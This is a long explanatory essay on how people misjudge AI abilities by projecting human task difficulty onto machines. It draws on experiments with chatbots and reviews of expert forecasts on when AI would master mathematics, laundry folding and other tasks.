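On average, people predicted ChatGPT's performance almost correctly, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

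As questions got harder for humans, participants' predictions of success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. This may be because they thought ChatGPT was very good at mathematics, and a very good student gets most of the hard questions right too. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for people fell by 3.5 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have projected human difficulty almost completely onto ChatGPT, rather than believing that it mattered only half as much to a machine.

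Another part of the experiment tested how seeing a single answer changed people's predictions. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would get a hard question right, saw its answer to a second question, and then predicted again. A correct answer raised their predictions more if people found the second question hard, and a wrong answer lowered them more if people found it easy. The ability model implies both effects.

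Difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. For each 10-point rise in the difficulty of the question they had seen, people's predictions were 1.6 points higher after a success and 0.8 points higher after a failure. So hard successes seem to have distorted people's beliefs at least as much as easy mistakes did. The study's design may have contributed, because people always predicted performance on a hard question, and success on another hard question may have seemed more relevant.

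### Choosing between a person and a machine

People can correct a wrong first impression if they see enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do in a second experiment, in which participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should answer a mathematics question. The questions were of two kinds, marked by color. People got 78% of the easier kind right and 23% of the harder kind, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to choose a person for the easier questions and the AI for the harder ones.

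Participants made 60 choices, learning after each one whether the answer was right. They then made a final choice for ten questions of each kind. For half of them, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo, and its answers appeared as if somebody were typing them. For the others, it was a "black box", described in the instructions without reference to a person.

In the Morgan group, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of question, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer participants chose the best policy in the Morgan group (55%) than in the black-box group (73%). Making the AI seem human thus led more people to use it for questions that people answered better.

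Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with the ability model. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard questions concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them on easy ones too, while someone who sees it lose on easy questions concludes that it has less ability and must also lose on hard ones. An observer who projects completely would therefore never settle on using the AI for only one kind of question. Someone who refuses to use it at all also never sees the evidence that would change their mind.

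But most participants in both groups settled on the best policy, so few can have been projecting completely by the end. The groups were also small, with 59 and 58 people. An earlier run with about 150 people in each group also found less overuse of the black box, but no increase in the share who chose the best policy. The researchers thought that many participants in that run had misjudged which questions were hard for people, so in the second run they labeled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school". The effect on overuse is better supported than the improvement in people's decisions because it appeared in both runs.

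In this experiment, overusing the AI also did less harm than underusing it. The best policy would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20, using the AI for everything would average 13.2, and never using it would average 10.1. With different success rates, overuse could easily do more harm than underuse.

### Parents and a confused chatbot

The third experiment used a real product. Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData, a website for parents that the economist Emily Oster founded. At the time, Dewey matched each user's question to a stored question and displayed an answer that people had already checked. When it made a mistake, it typically showed a good answer to a different question from the one the user had asked.

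Some of these mistakes are easier to understand than others. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger because it isn't about car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs like this from real conversations, after other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

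They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the strange ones. Trust in Dewey fell 75% further among those who saw the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the strange mistakes and 3.3% of the others used the chatbot. That is only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

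This experiment concerned the similarity between questions rather than their difficulty, but the reasoning is much the same. A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be careless or confused. Dewey measured similarity differently from a person, and most of its answers were very useful.

It is less clear that the parents were wrong. They had seen only five conversations and could not know how often Dewey made such mistakes. A parent who recognizes a near miss may be able to rephrase the question, but a bizarre answer gives no hint of what went wrong. The trial shows that strange mistakes put people off, but it does not show that those who left would have been better off staying.

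### Evidence from other models and tasks

GPT-3.5 is more than three years old, and its record on 414 school questions is a poor guide to AI in 2026. Even among models of its time, it was unusual in showing no relationship at all between how hard questions were for people and how well it answered them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. Almost without exception, the models did worse on questions that people would expect to be harder. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with sums of up to 100 digits, which makes a relationship easier to find.

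The relationship also depends on the task. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that language models grading short written answers did not reliably do better on questions where human graders agreed with one another, and it warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". However, disagreement among graders is a loose measure of difficulty because it often comes from vague instructions.

The closest recent test of whether people still infer a machine's ability from human difficulty had mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each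 success.

Bids clearly fell as the number of errors rose, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but that difference could have been due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, their expectations of how well AI would perform fell more after errors on easy diagrams. In an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, from 2022, people likewise thought a program less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy.

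Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is. Calculators work very differently from people, but people know what they are good for. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on small diagrams could bid less for those. The contrast in difficulty was also weak, because the most complicated diagrams in the demonstration had only seven boxes. The step from fourth-grade arithmetic to high-school mathematics is much larger.

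Easy errors did lower the bids of one group, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI and who saw the tool fail five times. This fits the prediction that projection is strongest in those who know least about AI, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, projection may weaken as people get used to AI.

### From one subject to another

The ability model works best within one subject, but people also have to decide whether success in one subject is evidence of ability in another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgment. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions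 came from 79 tests in subjects including mathematics, law and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. A correct answer in college physics might lead them to expect success in elementary mathematics, but it would not affect what they expect in Japanese literature. This is sensible, and it limits how many other estimates people revise after seeing the model miss one easy question.

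People run into trouble when they generalize from what a model can do and its other abilities don't match their expectations. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. The first model soon fails at calculus, so the user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets ten correct answers. The user sees the second model succeed at calculus, which is harder, so they trust it with all 30 questions and get 20 correct answers. The second model is more capable, but a third of its answers are wrong.

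Vafa and colleagues found this problem in practice when they used their data to predict which questions people would give to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. These models are old too, but the reason for the problem does not depend on their age. An impressive answer makes people trust a model with more questions, including some it can't answer.

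People expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, according to a January 2023 experiment described in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate in each topic as the human partners.

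People who received no feedback expected an AI partner to outscore them by 3 points and a human partner by only 0.8. Those who learned their partner's scores adjusted their expectations quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners.

Participants also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although the true correlations between topics were similar for both. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It leads people to apply the ability model's main assumption more strongly to machines than to humans, when the record of chess programs and language models suggests they should apply it less strongly.

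One result suggests that people don't simply treat an AI as another person. When participants thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimates for a human partner but hardly changed them for an AI. They seem to have assumed that what they found hard would also be hard for other people, but less so for a machine. The high scores they expected from the AI may explain part of this difference, as they did in the mathematics experiment.

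Two differences between the studies may explain why participants generalized freely in Kelly and colleagues' study but seldom in Vafa and colleagues'. Kelly and colleagues' participants saw a score on 12 questions, which is much stronger evidence than the single answer shown in the other study. Kelly and colleagues also used four trivia topics, which are more alike than Vafa and colleagues' 79 academic and professional tests.

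### When the task is easy for both

People can also overrate AI on tasks it does correctly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Everyone could finish these tasks without help in under five minutes.

Participants predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had predicted their unaided times quite accurately. On the easier half of the tasks, the chatbot made them about 10 seconds slower. Much of the time with the chatbot went on writing the request, which took 49 seconds on average, and most of the rest went on reading the reply.

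People kept making the mistake after using the chatbot. Those who did their first two tasks with it chose it for 45% of the next ones, compared with 28% for those who started without it. Those who started with it were also more likely to believe that it was saving them time.

Projection of human difficulty does not explain this well. Participants expected help from another person to save only about 11 seconds, so they were not treating the chatbot as a human helper. They were probably right that the tasks would be easy for it, but they overlooked the work of asking, which takes up a larger share of the time when the task is short. Knowing what is easy for a machine is therefore not enough to decide when to use one.

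### Projection, anthropomorphism and anthropodenial

Anthropomorphism means crediting a machine or an animal with human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes the usual worry as "giving too much mind to machines". In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for the opposite mistake, refusing to see humanlike traits that other animals do have. The word applies equally well to machines.

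Projecting human difficulty onto a machine differs from both because it concerns which tasks the machine will succeed at, not what kind of thing it is. A person can be certain that a chatbot has no mind and still expect long sums to be harder for it than short ones, or think of a chatbot as a friend and know that it can't spell.

Projecting human traits onto a machine can even support anthropodenial, the denial that it has human-like traits. People often argue that a program that can't count the letters in "strawberry" can't really be reasoning. The argument depends on treating the program as human, because such a mistake would be good evidence of a general inability to reason only in a person.

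Judging a machine by human standards can lead people to underrate it as well as overrate it. A person who couldn't count the letters in a short word would be unsuitable for most office jobs, and anyone who applies that standard to a language model will underrate it. A person who could solve research-level mathematics problems could be trusted to add up a restaurant bill, but a model's success on such problems is much weaker evidence that it will get every bill right.

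Whether people more often overestimate or underestimate a model probably depends on what they see. Companies announce successes on hard tasks, while users share screenshots of silly failures. Two people who reason the same way could therefore reach opposite views of the same model.

The two tendencies are still connected. In the delegation experiment, a name and a humanlike logo were enough to increase overuse. This was partly because participants expected more of Morgan from the start, but the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for those expectations. They suggest that people rely more on human difficulty when an AI looks more human. If so, designers who make a chatbot seem friendlier may also be making its abilities harder to judge.

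### Why easy failures still matter

Projection is a reasonable first guess for most users, who know very little about how an AI system works or what it learned from, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call it an error. Learning about each task separately avoids false assumptions but takes much longer. The guess is better when machine difficulty follows human difficulty more closely. The guess was useless for GPT-3.5 on the TIMSS questions, but it would be quite helpful on the puzzles where the correlation was 0.6 to 0.7.

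Failures on easy tasks also matter regardless of what they reveal about general ability, because people who want to use a machine without checking everything need to know of some range of tasks where it does not fail. Zhou and colleagues found almost no such range in the models they tested. The models solved some very hard problems but failed some very easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

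A model can become more capable and less reliable for its users at the same time. For example, early language models couldn't add 20 and 183, so nobody relied on them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people started using them as calculators. A failure on "Add 3913 and 92" then does harm, because the user has stopped checking.

Simple mistakes were still common in more recent models, although test scores can exaggerate how common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked older, supposedly solved tests by hand. In most of them, the majority of apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. Even after the researchers removed these flaws, almost every leading model made real mistakes on almost every test.

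A model may also succeed once and fail when the request changes slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) examined simple instructions, such as keeping to a given number of words. GPT-5 followed these instructions 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% when it had to succeed on ten closely related versions of a request. For a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 83% to 40%. Someone who tried the smaller model once would probably greatly overestimate its reliability.

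Users also have a practical reason to pay attention to easy questions, which are often the only ones they can mark. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique but can notice the wrong name on the chart. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking a model's answers frequently overlooked its errors on difficult questions. Apparent successes on hard questions therefore deserve less weight than the ability model gives them, unless somebody competent has checked the answers.

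When a machine fails at a task people find easy, the failure is good evidence about whether to leave it unsupervised on similar work, but much weaker evidence about the hardest thing it can do. A mathematician who checks every proof in Lean loses little if the model that wrote the proofs sometimes miscounts letters. A pharmacy that uses a model to copy doses from prescriptions doesn't need it to be good at mathematics, and one misplaced decimal point could kill a patient.

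## Whether forecasters erred by judging from human difficulty

Forecasters have even less evidence than users, because the machine they are judging does not exist yet. One of the few things they know about a task is how hard people find it. If they rely on this too heavily, their predicted dates should be too late for tasks people find hard and too early for tasks people find easy.

### Chess and the AI effect

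The best-known early forecast about chess was much too optimistic. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years computers would become world chess champion and discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. Very few people can do either, so Simon and Newell can't have expected human difficulty to hold machines back for long.

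David Levy, a Scottish chess master, was more cautious. In 1968 he bet McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but in 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter was applying the ability model to a machine by assuming that a program, like a person, would need a good mind to beat everyone at chess.

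Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess the year before, when the machine won its first game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, and he compared the machine's method to flying without flapping one's wings.

This kind of revision is common and is known as the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people decide that the task never needed intelligence. Hofstadter had described the habit in the same 1979 book, crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

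Deciding that a task needed less intelligence than expected once a machine has done it is sometimes a sound inference, though critics call it moving the goalposts. Hofstadter had said in advance that world-class chess would come with general intelligence and a taste for poetry. Neither appeared, so he was right to conclude that chess is weak evidence of general ability in a machine. The habit is harder to defend when nobody has said beforehand what a success would show. Then no success can count, and forecasters learn nothing from their mistakes. For example, someone who thought a theorem would need deep insight may decide, after a machine proves it, that it needed only search. They then have no reason to ask why their predicted date was wrong.

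### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Surveys of AI researchers are a better test than a few famous remarks, because they cover many tasks and give dates. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016, all of whom had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Between 24 and 52 of them made forecasts for each of 32 tasks. Some named the years by which a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of managing the task, while others gave the chance of success by certain years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

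They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 researchers replying in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Most of the 2022 dates in the table below come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He took the plain median of the answers, so these dates are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Task | For people | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Machines in late 2026 |
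|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Easy | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Easy | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 | No sign of it |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Very hard | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems | Very hard | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Largely done |
| Write a bestseller | Very hard | 2049 | 2032 | By 2033 | Unclear |
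| Do a surgeon's job | Very hard | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 | Not done |

The laundry question was when a machine would fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The researchers in 2016 expected this to take 5.6 years. More than ten years later, Gobano's robot folds towels at 68% of a person's speed, and Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. The researchers expected it to take 8.4 years before a robot not specially built for the job could assemble any LEGO set by following its instructions. That still looks some way off, since the best furniture-building robot in Epoch AI's review left all the screws to a person.

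The Putnam is a mathematics contest for university students in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The forecast date was therefore about 25 years too late.

The case of publishable theorems is less clear. To meet the survey's definition, a machine must prove them "routinely and autonomously" and also think of the theorems to prove. The models of 2026 have proved hundreds of new results, but people chose most of the problems. If machines need another five years to choose good problems themselves, the forecast will still have been 28 years too late.

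The last two tasks can't show whether the predictions were right. The forecasters expected machines to replace surgeons by 2053. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human control, but the organs were outside the animal and the robot was slower than a surgeon. The novel only has to be good enough for the New York Times bestseller list, and nobody can tell whether an unpublished book meets that standard.

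The four tasks with a usable result all fit the suspicion that researchers judged by human difficulty. Both tasks that are easy for people have taken longer than the researchers expected, and both that are very hard took much less time. The errors were larger for mathematics. The Putnam took little more than a quarter of the forecast time, while laundry has already taken nearly twice as long as forecast.

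Moravec's paradox was already famous by 2016, yet the researchers expected AI to handle laundry 37 years before it produced publishable mathematics. Anyone who believed the paradox would have expected the opposite order.

### Tasks that don't fit

Six tasks are a small sample, and the pattern is less clear in a longer list. The same researchers predicted that machines would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 3.6 years, though very few people are that good. A program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, almost exactly when they predicted. They predicted six years for the video game StarCraft. So they did not rank tasks only by how hard people find them. They seem to have thought games were easy for machines, which is understandable because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a few months earlier.

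That rule also failed. The forecasters expected that within three years machines would beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. This was the task they expected soonest, but Alexander found that machines still had not managed it by 2023.

Running is another exception. Outrunning the fastest people over five kilometers of city streets is extremely hard for a person, and forecasters expected robots to do it in 2028. Robots have already beaten the human half-marathon record, so that date looks reasonable, if slightly late.

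The surveys also asked about whole jobs. In 2016, researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to take over truck driving in about 11 years, surgery in 41 and AI research in 124. In 2023, respondents named jobs they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Manual trades such as plumbing were not among the top five.

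The respondents seem to have judged by human difficulty again, since these jobs take years of training. But they were also judging their own work, and people know more about the difficulties of their own job than about those of other jobs. Plumbers might have put plumbing last for the same reason.

### How the dates moved

Forecast dates for the hardest tasks changed substantially between surveys. If researchers had always gone by human difficulty, their mistakes should have stayed the same. On Alexander's figures, between 2016 and 2022 the Putnam moved 24 years closer, publishable theorems 29 years and the bestselling novel 14, while laundry moved five and a half years further away. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and find that 15 had moved later and three earlier.

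Progress in language models probably explains the large changes. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report a 2019 survey in which researchers forecast the bestseller for 2034. They suggest that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, may have made respondents more optimistic. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, a year after the first survey.

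The 2022 forecasts failed differently. ChatGPT appeared about four months after that survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on decided that it had met five more of the listed milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also predicted that machines would win at poker in 2027, though machines had done so three years before the survey. Alexander estimates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected machines to achieve the tasks and the actual order.

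Human difficulty does not explain these mistakes well. One task that AI achieved earlier than forecast was answering factual questions that anyone could look up on Google, which is easy for most people. By 2022, researchers were underestimating language models on both easy and hard tasks.

The old pattern persisted, however. The 2023 survey added a question about solving a famous open problem, such as one with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The researchers estimated that this would take AI 27 years, compared with 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, while no robot could yet wire a house.

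### Forecasts of competition mathematics

Researchers who fill in a survey have little reason to think hard about each date, while professional forecasters stake money or their reputation on the result. In two contests, these forecasters answered questions about mathematics.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized the first in August 2021 with the forecasting company Hypermind. One question concerned MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7%. The test's creators had also tried it on a few people. A computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

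| Test | For people | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Hard | 13% | 50% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | Hard | 57% | 68% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | Easy | 73% | 75% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool a program | Easy | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by the middle of 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, came within two points of that three years early. The forecasters underestimated progress most on the tests that are hard for people and were nearly right about the easy ones. They were slightly too optimistic about the altered images, which most people recognize without noticing anything odd.

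Four tests are too few to establish a rule, and almost all of the pattern comes from MATH. But these forecasters were not complacent. Steinhardt was surprised by how high their forecast for 2025 was.

The second contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts estimated 8.6%. The superforecasters' typical date for a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

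In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A single surprise is weak evidence that the forecasters erred, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. But both groups also forecast too low on the tournament's three other questions about AI test scores. Their forecasts were best for a test of reading long passages, the easiest of the four tests for people. The superforecasters gave the actual result on that test a 20% chance, and the experts gave it 44%.

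Both models failed on the sixth olympiad problem, which was also the hardest for the human contestants. Human difficulty would have been a good guide for ranking the six problems, but the forecasters misjudged how soon machines would reach the level of the whole exam.

### Rival explanations

General caution among forecasters could explain why their dates for mathematics were too late, but not why their dates for laundry, LEGO and Angry Birds were all too early. People weren't cautious about driving either. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

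Forecasters have also become less cautious in predicting when AI will be able to do research. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, the sort of work that respondents in 2016 thought AI would need a century to take over. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, forecasters in late 2024 expected AI to close most of the remaining gap to the best human score within a year. In 2025, o4-mini, given 32 hours, outperformed the median human expert on average across five of the problems.

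Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. The forecasts for laundry fit this explanation, since respondents put it about five years away in both 2016 and 2022. Across all the tasks, the typical predicted date slipped by three years in the six years between the surveys. It would have slipped by six if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

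Alexander writes that respondents put "easy-sounding" things about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. How hard a task sounds depends mostly on how hard it would be for a person, so his explanation partly describes how someone answering quickly would project human difficulty onto AI.

Vague questions are a more serious problem for grading these forecasts. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a machine for it within a year, even if none chose to. Nobody can observe whether a laboratory could build something it hasn't tried to build. Perhaps a company that spent a billion dollars on folding clothes would already match a shop employee. Alexander graded laundry against the best humans, a higher standard than the survey's, and counted it as late.

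The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave an answer of 17 years when asked how long it would be until machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked for the chance of this happening by certain years, their answers implied 34 years. The 2016 survey's date for a machine writing a bestseller is 2046, 2049 or 2059, depending on who calculated it and how.

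These problems make it hard to interpret an error of four or five years in the laundry forecast, but they matter much less for mathematics. Even if a different wording had halved the 34 years forecast for the Putnam, the predicted date would have been 2033, still eight years too late.

New methods are the best-supported explanation. In 2016 no language model could write a convincing paragraph, let alone a proof. Minerva's score on MATH depended partly on having the model write out its reasoning step by step and then taking the most common of many answers. Researchers published both techniques for language models in early 2022, after the contest had begun, so the forecasters could not have known about them.

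Unforeseen methods explain why the dates were wrong, but not why forecasters put laundry too early and mathematics too late. Forecasters who knew only that some new method would come along would have had no reason to expect it to help with laundry first. Human difficulty is the obvious candidate for what made laundry look closer, and the experiments with ChatGPT and school mathematics show that ordinary people do reason this way. Nobody has shown that AI researchers do, because the surveys asked for dates but not reasons. A survey that also asked respondents how hard each task is for people could settle the matter fairly cheaply.

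### A forecast based on the paradox

Erdil did the opposite of the 2016 researchers. In December 2024 he used his version of the paradox to predict which work machines would take over earlier and which later. The first group contained the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, as well as software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. The second contained jobs that need good eyes and hands, such as those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. It did not include all in-person work, because he thought that some, such as teaching and pharmacy, requires little complicated movement.

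Two years later, his forecast has been most clearly right about mathematics. He saw only one obstacle there, a lack of good training data, and expected companies to overcome it by paying people to write some and having machines generate the rest. His forecast also fits software, where the best models can complete well-specified projects that take a person a week.

He was probably right about music, too. In a 2025 survey commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three songs, two of them made entirely by AI, and only 3% could tell which were which. Guessing would have done better, so the listeners must have had wrong ideas about what AI music sounds like. This result still falls short of the milestone in the 2016 survey, which required a song that *experienced* listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist.

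There is much less evidence on management. Erdil thought that people are unusually bad at running large organizations, which would make the work easier to improve on. But he also expected data to be especially scarce and thought that laws and social pressure would keep people in these jobs, so he predicted that managers would become more productive, not that there would be fewer of them. The closest evidence comes from tests by METR and Epoch AI, in which models did worst on tasks that called for judgment. Neither organization tested management directly, but the results suggest that models would also do poorly at making a manager's decisions.

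No machine has replaced mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. The prediction that none would was easy to get right over two years, because it would have been right over any two years since these occupations began.

Driving depends heavily on perception and movement, so by Erdil's reasoning it should resist automation longer than software engineering. But when he published his list, Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several cities, and no company had replaced its programmers. He could answer that driving is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it, or that a driverless car doesn't need robotic fingers. If his theory can be made to fit driving this easily, though, it doesn't predict much about the next physical job.

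Erdil's success is also less impressive than it looks because, a week before he wrote, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model could solve 25% of the original FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Anyone who extended the trends of 2024 would have named mathematics and software without thinking about evolution. Erdil recommended combining the two methods, and thought comparisons with the brain were most useful for tasks that machines can't yet do at all, where there is no trend to extend.

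A forecast made before the trends were visible would be a fairer test. Moravec's 1998 landscape of human abilities implied that machines would master theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. This order proved more accurate than the one the researchers gave in 2016. But in 2000 he published a timetable in which robots would do chores by 2010 and reason like people only decades later. Anyone planning by the paradox would have had to choose between these conflicting forecasts.

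### Alarm, false comfort and slow adoption

Narayanan thinks the paradox does harm in two ways. People who believe reasoning is easy for machines expect AI to soon be superhuman at science or at running companies and governments. He thinks this has led them to favor extreme policies, such as funding AI research at the expense of human scientists, and to warn of a "white collar bloodbath". People who believe physical work is hard for machines wrongly see no need to prepare for robots that take jobs or hurt someone.

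Narayanan supports the second point with the history of computer vision. Believers in the paradox used to cite vision as a hard problem, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* was published. In his account, the field had lacked enough computing power. A field can look stuck for decades and then move quickly once it gets the one thing it lacked. In robotics that may be data, and Holson has already cut his forecast for home robots by more than half.

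The alarm about AI reasoning looks less foolish now than it did when Narayanan wrote in January 2026. Those who raised it were right about mathematics, but machines still fall short of experts in law, management and most of science, as he expected. He had acknowledged that he might be wrong about reasoning and that a breakthrough could come the next day.

The paradox is probably not to blame for either attitude, though. Narayanan reports from his own experience that many researchers generalize from chess to open domains, but he gives no evidence that they got the idea from Moravec. The researchers of 2016 expected robots to fold laundry within six years and machines to need decades for mathematics, so they were neither comfortable about robots nor alarmed about reasoning.

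He advises relying less on forecasts. He argues that new technology spreads so slowly that society can wait until a machine works and still have time to adapt. Electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through long shafts and belts, and the greatest savings from electricity came only when owners rebuilt the factory so that each machine had its own motor. Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments plenty of time to plan for the drivers who would lose their jobs.

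The advice works best for machines that somebody has to build, install and insure. A robot that folded clothes perfectly in a laboratory tomorrow would still take years to reach most homes, so people would have some warning even if a breakthrough in robotics came very early.

Software needs much less preparation, because people already own the computers and phones it runs on. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its launch. Many of them use it only for small things, and companies have been slower to reorganize their work around it, so Narayanan's point about factories may still hold for jobs. It does not hold for mathematics, because a proof can be produced without a factory. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and mathematicians had to start checking them within days.

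Waiting is also risky when a few users can do serious damage. If a model can break into a power company's computers, the danger does not depend on how many other companies use it, and the first attack may come before anyone has had time to adapt.

Slow adoption does not remove the need to predict, either. Narayanan wants society to prepare for technology "that we actually know for sure is coming", and he thinks there was little reason to doubt self-driving cars when Waymo started. But governments did not act as if they were sure. They had seen the cars on the road, but they had also seen promises like Zimmer's fail. Fifteen years of warning helped only people who believed early on that the cars would come.
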